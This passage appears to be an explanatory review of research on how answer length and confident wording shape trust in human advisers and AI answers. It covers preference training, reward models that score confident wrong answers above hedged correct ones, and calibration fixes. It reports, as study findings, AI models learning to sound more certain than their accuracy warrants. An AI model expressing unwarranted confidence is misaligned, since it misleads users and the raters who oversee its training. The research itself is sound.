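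Students in all three groups, including those who knew more, rated the speaker as more expert when his arguments were long. Among those who had listed the most items, the average difference was about two points on a 15-point scale, although the study again found no reliable difference between groups. A knowledgeable rater might similarly reject a long answer's conclusion but still think its author well informed.

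Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, disputed the idea that people have two separate ways of processing a message. They proposed that people treat both arguments and cues as evidence and evaluate them in the same way. On this view, an uninvolved reader relies on length because it is easier to assess than the arguments. Both accounts imply that people should rely less on length when checking the content becomes easier or more worthwhile.

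### Longer explanations of AI answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of explanation length using real AI output. The study was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). It used GPT-3.5 from 2022 and PaLM 2 from 2023 to answer multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and the small version of GPT-4o from 2024 to answer trivia questions. All three models were several generations old by late 2026.

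The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited online. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. In one experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. In another, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The long versions had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, 64 for PaLM 2 and 95 for GPT-4o, and the short versions had medians of 34, 24 and 24. The shortest responses, with a median of 9 words, gave the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure" but no reasons.

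The models chose their answers before they wrote the explanations, so a longer explanation could not make an answer more accurate. People were still more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers without reasons. Steyvers and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference. The Bayes factor was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against none. Bayes factors do not measure the size of the effect.

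The extra text did not help people identify the correct answers. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the chance that a participant had given the correct one a higher probability was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons. Guessing would give 50%. The Bayes factor favored no difference between the two conditions by about four to one.

Long explanations could include additional reasons, and the shortest responses had none, so the responses differed in more than length. In one published example, a short explanation in the unsure style named one answer but ended by calling a different option correct. That contradiction could have been a good reason for lower confidence. Wood and colleagues kept the information closer to constant, but their participants judged opinions rather than factual answers.

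The same study measured what its authors call the calibration gap. A person is well calibrated if, among all the answers she considers 80% likely to be correct, about 80% are correct. To measure the error, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and calculated

$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N} \, |\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m|$$

Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, conf is the group's average confidence and acc is the share of its answers that were correct. Suppose a person gives 100 answers. She is 90% confident in 60 of them, and 60% of those are correct. She is 50% confident in the other 40, and 45% of those are correct. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.20.

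Users do not normally see the internal probabilities that the models assign to their answers. The calibration gap is the difference between the error in those probabilities and the error in people's estimates.

| Model | Error in the model's own probabilities | Error in people's estimates, ordinary explanations | Error in people's estimates, wording matched to the model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
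| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people's estimates were wrong mainly because they were overconfident. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, which may explain part of the overconfidence. GPT-4o answered 85% of a larger set of trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a participant who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. This explanation hardly applies to PaLM 2, whose accuracy was about 50% in both sets. The choice of questions also does not affect the comparison of explanation lengths, because each question appeared with explanations of every length.

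The last column of the table suggests a way to reduce the error. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the explanation's wording happened to match the model's internal probability, for example an unsure tone when that probability was low. People's estimates were more accurate in this subset, even though the length of explanations was not limited. However, the researchers simulated this with responses they had already collected, so no participant used a system that worked this way. They also chose the cutoffs for a match to give good results on those same responses.

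Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have taught models to write overly convincing explanations, because people tend to prefer detailed ones. They also suggest another possible cause that does not involve raters. Once a model has committed to an answer, it may produce whatever text makes that answer seem most likely, even if it is wrong.

### Whether experts see through padding

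That study could not test whether expertise removes the effect, because its participants knew too little. Those who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the models' accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, participants accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were correct 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's original answers to those questions.

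In an experiment published in 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave laypeople, students in a neuroscience course and neuroscience experts short descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or a bad explanation. Some explanations also included facts about the brain that were irrelevant to the reasoning. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. The laypeople and students also found explanations, especially bad ones, more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience, but the experts did not.

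The added neuroscience also made the explanations longer, so the laypeople and students might have been responding to length. Weisberg and two colleagues tested this in 2015 with 322 participants. Participants found longer explanations more satisfying, but neuroscience had a separate effect, so length did not account for all of its appeal. Experts had resisted irrelevant neuroscience in the 2008 study, but the 2015 study did not repeat the comparison with experts, so these results do not show that they would resist length alone.

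Padding can sway researchers in their own field. Alexander Goldberg and colleagues asked reviewers and authors at a 2022 machine learning conference to rate the quality of peer reviews, some of which contained extra text that added no information. Steyvers and colleagues note that people found the longer reviews more persuasive and informative.

The two results may differ because the tasks differed. Weisberg's experts judged whether an explanation made sense, which they could check against their knowledge of the brain. Goldberg's participants judged the quality of a review, and a long review can look like evidence that the reviewer took the work seriously. The Milwaukee experiment suggests a similar distinction, since students who knew more did not find long arguments more convincing but did think their author more expert. So expertise may protect raters better when they judge whether a claim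 is true than when they judge an answer's overall quality. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of judgment directly.

### When length is a valid cue

Length is a valid cue when the extra text contains relevant information that a poor answer would lack. Someone who knows little about a subject often runs out of things to say, so Wood and colleagues suggest that people could learn from experience that strong arguments tend to be long. A second independent reason can also make a conclusion more probable, unlike a restatement of the first. The answer about lead, for instance, would be longer and more useful if it named a suitable type of filter.

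Length is a less reliable sign of correctness in AI answers than in human writing. People usually have to do more work to write a longer argument, but a model needs only a different instruction, and it can explain a wrong answer at the same length as a right one. Training on votes that favor longer answers can make length even less reliable, and the same can happen with a confident tone.

According to Macmillan's *Characteristics of the Message*, a psychology textbook chapter, weak or repeated arguments can irritate an attentive audience and lead it to reject the message. Longer messages tend to be more persuasive when the audience is paying little attention. This suggests that more time would help raters only if they used it to examine the content. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers, so their study cannot show whether the preference for long explanations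 would persist after fact-checking.

There is little evidence on length from outside Western countries. Wood and colleagues tested students at one American university, and Steyvers and colleagues recruited only native English speakers in the United States. Two of the 17 samples in the typeface study came from the Technion in Israel, and neither showed a reliable effect, but those participants were solving puzzles rather than judging explanations. The PRISM raters came from many countries and tended to prefer longer answers, but an overall preference rate cannot show whether the preference is equally strong in each country.

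If people learn from experience that length indicates strength, their preference for longer answers should depend on what they usually read. It might be weaker where teachers and editors reward brevity than where they reward elaborate answers. Testing this would require giving people in several countries short and padded versions of the same answer in their own languages.

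## The overconfident financial adviser

People who cannot check advice may judge it by how confident the adviser sounds. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. In the best-known experiments on it, students chose between two advisers who gave tips on imaginary stocks.

### Two advisers who are right equally often

In 1996 J. Frank Yates and colleagues proposed that people prefer forecasters who give extreme probabilities, close to 0% or 100%. Paul Price and Eric Stone tested the idea in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In each of three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate, fairly well calibrated estimates, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme ones. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference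 for overconfident financial advisors*, the advisers forecast 24 stocks and got the same number right, but two thirds of the students preferred to hire the overconfident one.

Two advisers can be right equally often and still differ in calibration, because a forecast has both a direction and a strength. In the invented example below, the advisers always agree on whether a stock is more likely to rise or fall.

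| Stock | Moderate adviser's chance of a rise | Extreme adviser's chance of a rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 95% | Rose |
| B | 75% | 95% | Rose |
| C | 75% | 95% | Rose |
| D | 75% | 95% | Fell |
| E | 25% | 5% | Fell |
| F | 25% | 5% | Fell |
| G | 25% | 5% | Fell |
| H | 25% | 5% | Rose |

Both advisers get the direction right for six of the eight stocks. Three of the four stocks that the moderate adviser rated at 75% rose, as did one of the four rated at 25%, so the moderate adviser's calibration error is zero. The extreme adviser's is 0.20. A client who believes the 95% forecasts would accept a bet that wins $1 if the stock rises and loses $9 if it falls. If the true chance is 75%, she would lose an average of $1.50 per bet.

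The students rated the extreme adviser as more knowledgeable, and in the third experiment they also thought this adviser had made more correct forecasts. Both beliefs were related to which adviser they preferred. Price and Stone's model assumes that people use an adviser's confidence to infer how often the adviser gets the direction right and how much the adviser knows, and that they base their preference on those beliefs. If the model is right, the students wanted accurate advice but misjudged which adviser was giving it.

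Gideon Keren and Karl Teigen had suggested another explanation in 2001. Extreme forecasts separate good stocks from bad ones more sharply, so people may prefer them simply because they are easier to act on. The students' ratings of knowledge fit Price and Stone's account better. But a student who liked the clearer forecasts might also have rated that adviser as more knowledgeable, so the ratings don't rule out Keren and Teigen's explanation.

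If raters in AI training chose the more confident-sounding of two equally good answers two-thirds of the time, the reward model would score that answer about 0.69 points higher.

### When trusting confidence makes sense

Price and Stone did not know that Thomas and McFadyen had already used the term "confidence heuristic" in 1995, for a theory of how two people with shared interests make decisions. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) explain the heuristic with an example of two friends choosing a restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both places and told her which is better, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably sound more confident than Ben, and it makes sense for him to go along with her even if she never mentions her sister.

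The theory assumes that speakers express about as much confidence as their information justifies, and that listeners find confident speakers more persuasive. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that, under these conditions, partners who want the same outcome can exchange information efficiently and settle on the best joint choice.

Suppose two partners each choose one of two options. They earn 40p each if both choose the correct one, 20p each if both choose the wrong one, and nothing if they choose differently. One has evidence that makes her right 90% of the time, and the other is guessing. If both follow her evidence, each earns an average of 38p. If both follow his guess, each earns 30p. If they ignore each other, the average falls to 19p because they choose differently half the time. The guesser can gain from his partner's evidence without understanding it, as long as he knows which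 of them is surer and she expresses her confidence honestly.

Pulford and colleagues note that the theory does not cover people whose interests conflict. They give the example of a used-car dealer who promises that a car will last five more years. The dealer may know more than the customer, but has a reason to sound sure regardless. Many professional advisers are in a similar position, because they earn money when clients take their advice, whether or not it is accurate.

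Advisers may exaggerate their confidence even when it does them no good. Van Zant's *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (2021) compared advisers with people who made the same kinds of judgments privately. The advisers were more overconfident, even after the people they advised had penalized them for it. They were most overconfident when others would assess their competence and they stood to gain from looking competent.

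### Partners who share a reward

Pulford and colleagues tested whether better evidence makes people more confident, and whether that confidence makes them more persuasive, in three experiments with students at a British university. The students worked in pairs, with payoffs like those in the example above. On most trials one partner had strong evidence and the other weak, and they could talk before each made a choice.

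In the first experiment, 56 students working in pairs tried to identify a suspect among nine photographs. Each partner had a computer-made likeness of the kind police use. One closely resembled the suspect, and the other did not strongly resemble anyone. In the second, 82 students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. In the third, 78 students did the same task, some talking face to face and others using instant messages.

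| Task | Partner with strong evidence persuaded the other | Partner with weak evidence persuaded the other | Partners chose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 60.9% | 31.9% | 7.1% |
| Shapes | 85.8% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Shapes, in person or by message | 84.8% | 9.6% | 5.6% |

The partner with strong evidence was more confident in all three experiments, and usually persuasive. Partners persuaded each other as well by instant message as in conversation, so the effect does not seem to require a firm voice or a steady gaze. Speed is one cue that is still available in text. Students with strong evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials, and students who did so more often were more persuasive even when their evidence was weak.

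The pattern was weakest for faces. The pairs had plenty to discuss, such as eyebrows and earrings, and often ran out of time. Even strong evidence could mislead, since people in a pilot study who used it alone chose the intended face only 73% of the time. The partner with strong evidence also tended to be less persuasive when the confidence levels the two likenesses had produced in the pilot differed by less than about 25 points out of 100. Pulford and colleagues concluded that people rely more on confidence when they cannot easily put their reasons into words. In the third experiment, students who were more dominant and less open to new experience were better at persuading partners on weak evidence.

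These results support the theory's claim that partners who cooperate usually settle on the answer backed by better information. They are weaker evidence about how listeners respond to confidence itself, because the researchers changed students' confidence only indirectly, by varying the evidence they saw. In the shape tasks, the weak evidence was a target midway in size between the two options, so the student who saw it had little reason to resist any suggestion. The payoffs also rewarded agreement on a wrong answer, which gave students another reason to defer.

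### What happens when the adviser is wrong

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues separated confidence from accuracy in experiments with college students, published in 2007 as *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*. In one experiment, described in The Psychologist, people judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it showed that the confident witness could sound sure and be wrong.

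MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued in 2008 that people presume a speaker's confidence is justified until they have evidence about the speaker's calibration, and then judge the speaker by whether the confidence was warranted. This account differs from a simple preference for confidence because it predicts that the preference will disappear, or even reverse, once people can see the speaker's errors.

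Price and Stone's students had some information about the advisers' accuracy and still preferred the extreme one. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) suspected that the students had found calibration hard to assess, because keeping track of 24 stock forecasts takes much more effort than noticing that a witness was wrong. They therefore ran two studies in which they controlled how easily people could learn whether an adviser was right.

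In the first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant saw estimates from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average that a weight fell within a given ten-pound range, and unsure ones were 30% sure. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong by at least two ranges, and participants learned the true weight after each final guess. More accurate guesses earned more tickets in a $100 lottery.

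Participants then rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale. Among accurate advisers, the confident ones scored 4.00 and the unsure ones 3.67. Among inaccurate advisers, the order reversed, with 2.23 for the confident and 2.84 for the unsure. The researchers also measured influence as the share of the distance that a participant moved toward the advice:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{|\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first guess}|}$$

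The influence score is the fraction of the distance from a person's first guess to the advice that they move in their final answer. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, receives advice of 180 and settles on 171 has a score of 0.7. Accurate advisers had more influence than inaccurate ones (0.84 against 0.54), but confident advisers had no more influence than unsure ones.

The second study used five photographs and 377 participants. Some got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy after each final guess, some got none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph.

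| Feedback on the adviser | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unsure advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, the difference in influence between confident and unsure advisers was too small to distinguish from chance. Without feedback, or when feedback cost a ticket, confident advisers had reliably more influence. Each feedback condition had only 120 to 131 people, so confident advisers might still have a small advantage when feedback is free. But in the first study, which also gave free feedback, unsure advisers had slightly more influence (0.71, compared with 0.67 for confident advisers).

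Confidence affected credibility ratings less consistently. Without feedback, participants rated confident advisers as more credible (3.54 versus 3.20), but those who could buy feedback showed no reliable preference. Confidence could therefore influence people's guesses without raising their stated opinion of the adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that people rate credibility deliberately but may be partly unaware of how confidence affects their guesses.

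Only 44% of people offered feedback bought it at least once. Those with a confident adviser bought it an average of 0.63 times out of five, compared with 1.58 for those with an unsure adviser. This could make errors by confident advisers harder to discover. Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers had about twice as much influence as unsure ones (0.83 against 0.42). Among buyers, confidence made no difference to influence. However, people chose whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

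Participants may have had good reason not to buy a ticket. A ticket cost half the most they could earn on a photograph, and the feedback came only after the final guess, so it could help only with later photographs. A rater paid a fixed amount per comparison faces a similar choice when deciding whether to spend unpaid time looking something up.

Feedback may be less effective when advisers are right only some of the time. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, point out that the advisers in Sah and colleagues' study were always right or always wrong, so participants did not need to weigh each statement of confidence. Stanciu and Fiser describe a student who can ask either of two classmates for help with an equation. Both scored 70% on the last test, but Anna had expected 100% and Emma 60%. If Anna now says she is 90% sure and Emma says 70%, the student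 should adjust Anna's figure down and Emma's up, and ask Emma.

Stanciu and Fiser tested whether people make this correction. They had 60 online participants watch two fictitious players judge which of two pictures contained an alien. Over 120 trials, participants saw the right answer each time, along with regular summaries of each player's accuracy and confidence. They then had to bet on one player's answer when the two disagreed. Participants did not correct the players' stated confidence as predicted, but calibration had some effect, since the more confident player was more influential only when that player was also well calibrated. People can evidently learn to distrust someone who is confidently wrong five times in a row, but they may not learn how much to discount the confidence of someone who exaggerates a little.

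### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, distinguished advisers who seem unsure of themselves from advisers who say the event itself is uncertain. Across 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people judged confident advisers more favorably than advisers who said they were "not sure." They did not dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said one event was more likely than another.

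In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons report 12 later studies of whether people followed such advice. The 17,615 participants made predictions, mostly about sports, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They then saw another forecast, usually from a statistical model. Some saw only a single best guess, for example, that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also learned that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people followed the forecast more often when it included the range, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The result did not depend on whether participants knew how well the adviser had done before.

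One reason may be that a range helps people judge their own guesses. Someone who predicted 70 points can see that her guess lies outside the likely range, whereas from a single best guess of 45 she learns only that the model's estimate is lower. A range may also seem more credible than a single number to people who know that sports results are hard to predict.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Price and Stone's, since their moderate adviser also gave numerical probabilities and people still preferred the more confident one. The difference may arise because their participants compared two advisers forecasting the same stock, where a moderate probability can make one adviser look less informed than the other. Adding a range to a best guess only adds information. No experiment described here tested this explanation directly. If it is right, an adviser could state uncertainty about an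 event without losing much influence, but would lose some by expressing personal doubt.

### Experts, careful thinkers and other cultures

The evidence on expertise is indirect, because none of the experiments above tested professionals receiving advice in their own field. The participants were mostly students or online workers. Pulford and colleagues cite earlier work in which confidence was especially persuasive to people who lacked expertise. They add that when a problem has a demonstrably correct answer, someone who knows it can sometimes convince others by argument without sounding confident. Experts can follow such an argument more easily.

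Experienced professionals can still be poorly calibrated. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) that lawyers were overconfident about the outcomes of their cases, and those with more years of experience were no better calibrated. Asking lawyers to list reasons they might not achieve their goals did not improve their calibration. An experienced rater might be too sure of her own judgment to check an answer that sounds right.

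Studies disagree about how enjoying careful thought affects people's response to confidence. Price and Stone found that students who enjoy thinking hard liked the extreme adviser more, but Pulford and colleagues found that the same trait had no reliable effect on persuasion. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who scored lower on the cognitive reflection test took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who scored higher tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation allowed near certainty. The findings may disagree because this test measures resistance to tempting answers, which is a different trait from enjoying thought.

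Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. An adviser who was less confident on average could still seem more expert if their confidence varied enough. This resembles the way people judge calibration, but it requires several forecasts from the same adviser.

There is little cross-cultural evidence on how people respond to confident advisers. Yates and colleagues studied beliefs about national differences in overconfidence in 1996, but later research has mostly measured how well people judge their own accuracy. *Culture and Probability Judgment Accuracy* compared 108 Americans with 100 Mexicans, and then randomly assigned 195 bilingual Mexican Americans to answer in English or Spanish. Both comparisons showed cultural differences in how accurately people judged probabilities.

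The differences also depend on the task. Earlier studies had found Chinese participants more confident than Americans on general-knowledge questions. In *Overconfidence in memory of brand information* (2001), Chinese participants were not overconfident about their memory of brand information, and their confidence tracked their accuracy more closely than Western participants' did. How well confidence indicates accuracy may therefore vary between countries and between topics within a country, so listeners may learn to trust confidence to different degrees.

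Researchers have largely not tested whether a confident adviser has the same advantage where people regard modesty as a sign of competence. The main experiments on advisers cannot show this because their participants were American or British students, American online workers or native English speakers. Pulford and colleagues list cultural norms about how confident one should appear as a subject for future research.

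### A rater who never learns which answer was right

A rater who never learns which answer was right resembles the participants who received no feedback on their adviser. She will probably favor whichever of two answers sounds more confident, whether or not it is correct, especially when she cannot judge the reasons given. She will probably also be less inclined to check that answer. She may also rely on other cues, such as whether an answer agrees with what she already thinks.

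Experience alone is unlikely to correct a rater's trust in confident answers. People learn to distrust an overconfident adviser by noticing that the adviser was confident and wrong. A rater does not see the errors, and if the models are anonymous, she cannot tell which answers came from the same model. She could rate thousands of answers and still presume that a confident tone is justified. Experiments with confident and hedged AI answers can test this more directly than studies of human advisers, since AI answers usually include reasons and do not come from a human adviser.

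The presumption is riskier with a model than with a friend who wants the same outcome, because training on raters' choices can teach the model to sound sure when its answers do not warrant it. But if raters reliably voted against confident errors, training would directly reduce those errors, whereas Van Zant's advisers stayed overconfident after others penalized them.

For that to happen, raters would have to know about the errors. When the correct answer to a question is known, a company could show it to raters before they vote, without taking extra time or reducing their pay. Judging by the experiments, this should work best against answers that are confidently and plainly wrong. Answers that are usually right but slightly overconfident would be harder to correct for, because people seem to have trouble adjusting for this even after watching 120 examples.

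## Assertive and hedged AI answers in several languages

A written answer has no tone of voice, so its wording makes it sound sure or unsure. Linguists call the phrases that do this epistemic markers. Strengtheners, such as "it is definitely," signal certainty, and weakeners, such as "I think" or "maybe," signal doubt. An answer with neither is a plain statement. Most students preferred the more confident of two human financial advisers, and several research groups have looked for a similar preference when people judge AI answers. Differences between languages complicate the question, because a phrase that sounds doubtful in English may be the normal way to answer in Japanese.

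### Factual errors in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively. They also tested whether the tone affected people's ability to spot factual errors. Five models wrote 1,500 answers, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Online workers supplied 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table shows how often each group marked a factual error, excluding refusals.

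| Hidden instruction | Marked by workers | Marked by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| No style requested | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Workers marked errors in ordinary answers about a fifth as often as the authors did. They marked errors more than half as often as the authors in cautious answers, and less than a tenth as often in authoritative ones. Workers thought the cautious answers were the least accurate of the five kinds, while the authors found them the most accurate. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

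The workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google but had little time to do so. They earned 60p for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker would spend less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Checking still seems to have had some effect, since workers who did it before giving an overall score penalized errors more consistently than workers who gave only an overall score.

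The authors put "experts" in quotation marks when describing themselves and concede that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. They expected tone to matter and could easily recognize an authoritative answer. Their sample of 300 answers included only about 60 per instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The contrast between cautious and authoritative answers is more convincing, because the error rates found by the workers and by the authors moved in opposite directions. But that result compares hurried readers with careful ones, and the authors were not specialists in the subjects of the answers.

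A separate group of workers rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Their ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues caution that the direction of causation is unclear, since assertive answers may really be better, or people may perceive good answers as more assertive.

The hidden instructions help a little because they changed the tone on purpose. Authoritative answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and cautious answers scored lowest. But the cautious instruction was to respond as if unfamiliar with the topic, which made some answers less useful. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about it and described ordinary gin instead, so a low score for that answer is not rater bias.

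Complex answers also scored slightly higher, which seems to conflict with Oppenheimer's finding that needlessly long words make an author look less intelligent. But the simple answers came from models instructed to write as if talking to a child, a style few adults want. The complex answers also contained fewer factual errors, so complexity may have been a partly valid sign of accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that training on such ratings makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. The paper calls this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

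### A penalty for doubt

Raters seem to penalize doubt more than they reward certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched existing collections of preference pairs for expressions of doubt (weakeners) and certainty (strengtheners). Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In paired comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. This fits the ratings of answers produced under hidden instructions, which fell more for cautious answers than they rose for authoritative ones.

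Some of this penalty may be deserved. Zhou and colleagues also asked nine models multiple-choice questions and had them express their certainty. Answers with strengtheners were correct 53% of the time and those with weakeners 32% of the time, so answers that expressed doubt were more likely to be wrong. We therefore cannot tell from the votes alone how much of the penalty is bias.

The penalty was much larger in a reward model trained on these collections. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by a phrase such as "I think it's." Its average scores were 4.03 for plain phrases, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for weakeners. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 2.67 between strengtheners and weakeners implies that raters would choose the strengthener 94% of the time. The 8% difference in the actual votes, read as 54% against 46%, would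 correspond to a gap of only 0.16. Reward models may therefore exaggerate a weak tendency in the votes. But the phrases in this test stopped before naming a city, so the scores may not apply to complete answers.

Training seemed to have the effect these scores would predict. Among the GPT-3 models the team compared, the base model and the one trained only on examples used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners.

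### When people rely on an AI answer

The same researchers tested how epistemic markers affect people's willingness to rely on an answer. They showed 25 participants in the United States obscure questions about capital cities, each with the beginning of an AI answer but not the city it named. Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

Participants relied on 89% of answers with strengtheners, 86% of plain statements and 10% of answers with weakeners. Reliance varied widely by phrase within these categories, at 96% for "It's definitely", 44% for "I think it's" and 16% for "Maybe it's". Plain statements sounded almost as sure as emphatic ones, so a model can gain people's trust just by leaving out expressions of uncertainty. The models in the study rarely used epistemic markers unless prompted to.

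In three further experiments, each with 25 new participants, people did see the answers and received feedback over 50 questions. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking up the answer instead. When the AI's epistemic markers matched its accuracy, people learned to use them almost perfectly after about 20 questions.

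In another version, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 questions. Participants relied on 81% of answers with strengtheners in those rounds, although only 66% of such answers were correct. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but it was a sensible strategy under the scoring rules. Always relying on answers that are right 66% of the time earns an average of 0.32 points per question, while looking up the answer earns zero.

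The confident errors continued to affect people's choices after the markers became accurate again. Over the last 30 questions, participants who had seen those errors made the right choice only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for participants whose AI had instead been needlessly unsure about five correct answers. Feedback evidently helps people learn how far to trust an AI's wording, but a few confident errors can make that wording harder to interpret for some time. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so these results may overstate how easily people learn.

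### Newer reward models and newer assistants

These experiments used models accessed in 2023, several generations before those in use in late 2026. Newer reward models still give lower scores to answers that express doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a widely used benchmark and the older one that Zhou's team had examined.

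One study used questions with known answers to compare responses that began "The answer is" with responses that gave the same answer after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is." A reward model that can do the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five models tested preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. An assistant trained on such scores could therefore receive a higher reward for a direct wrong answer than for a hedged correct one.

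The penalty can be reduced without collecting new votes. Fein and colleagues compared the numbers inside a reward model when it read hedged and direct answers, and used the average difference to find a direction associated with hedging. If **h** is the list of numbers for one answer and **p** is that direction, scaled to length 1, the correction is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

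The subtraction removes the part of **h** along the hedging direction, and the reward model scores what remains. After this change, the models gave higher scores to direct answers on questions they had originally ranked correctly and to hedged answers on those they had ranked wrongly. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

These tests show that the penalty persists in reward models, but they do not show that people voting in 2026 would impose it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), a newer study of human responses, measured acceptance instead of votes. In a comparison condition, people accepted an AI partner's wrong contributions 59% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to only those contributions, acceptance fell to 34%. Acceptance of correct contributions, which had no hedges, did not change reliably.

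That perfect targeting required knowing the right answers. When the AI decided for itself where to hedge, 69% of its hedges fell on errors. People accepted those errors 41% of the time, down from 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They accepted the correct contributions that it hedged by mistake 49% of the time, down from 87%. People therefore respond strongly to hedges, but hedging helps them only if it is accurate, so raters can have a good reason to dislike an assistant that hedges indiscriminately.

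It is less clear whether newer assistants express doubt any better. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six openly available models released in 2024 and 2025. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant and usually includes RLHF, raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but increased the average calibration error by 0.13. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 0.03.

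The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The study did not include the leading commercial assistants. Because the researchers asked the models for their confidence, the results cannot show how often models express doubt unprompted in ordinary conversation.

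This overconfidence may have causes other than raters. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training that only rewards correct answers can also worsen calibration, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer. The paper describes rewarding accurate confidence as well. One way to do this is to subtract the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right 60% of the time then loses an average of 0.40 if its stated probability is always 100%, but only 0.24 if it is always 60%. In the paper's experiments, rewarding accurate confidence improved both accuracy and calibration. This method needs answers that a program can check.

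### The same phrase in different languages

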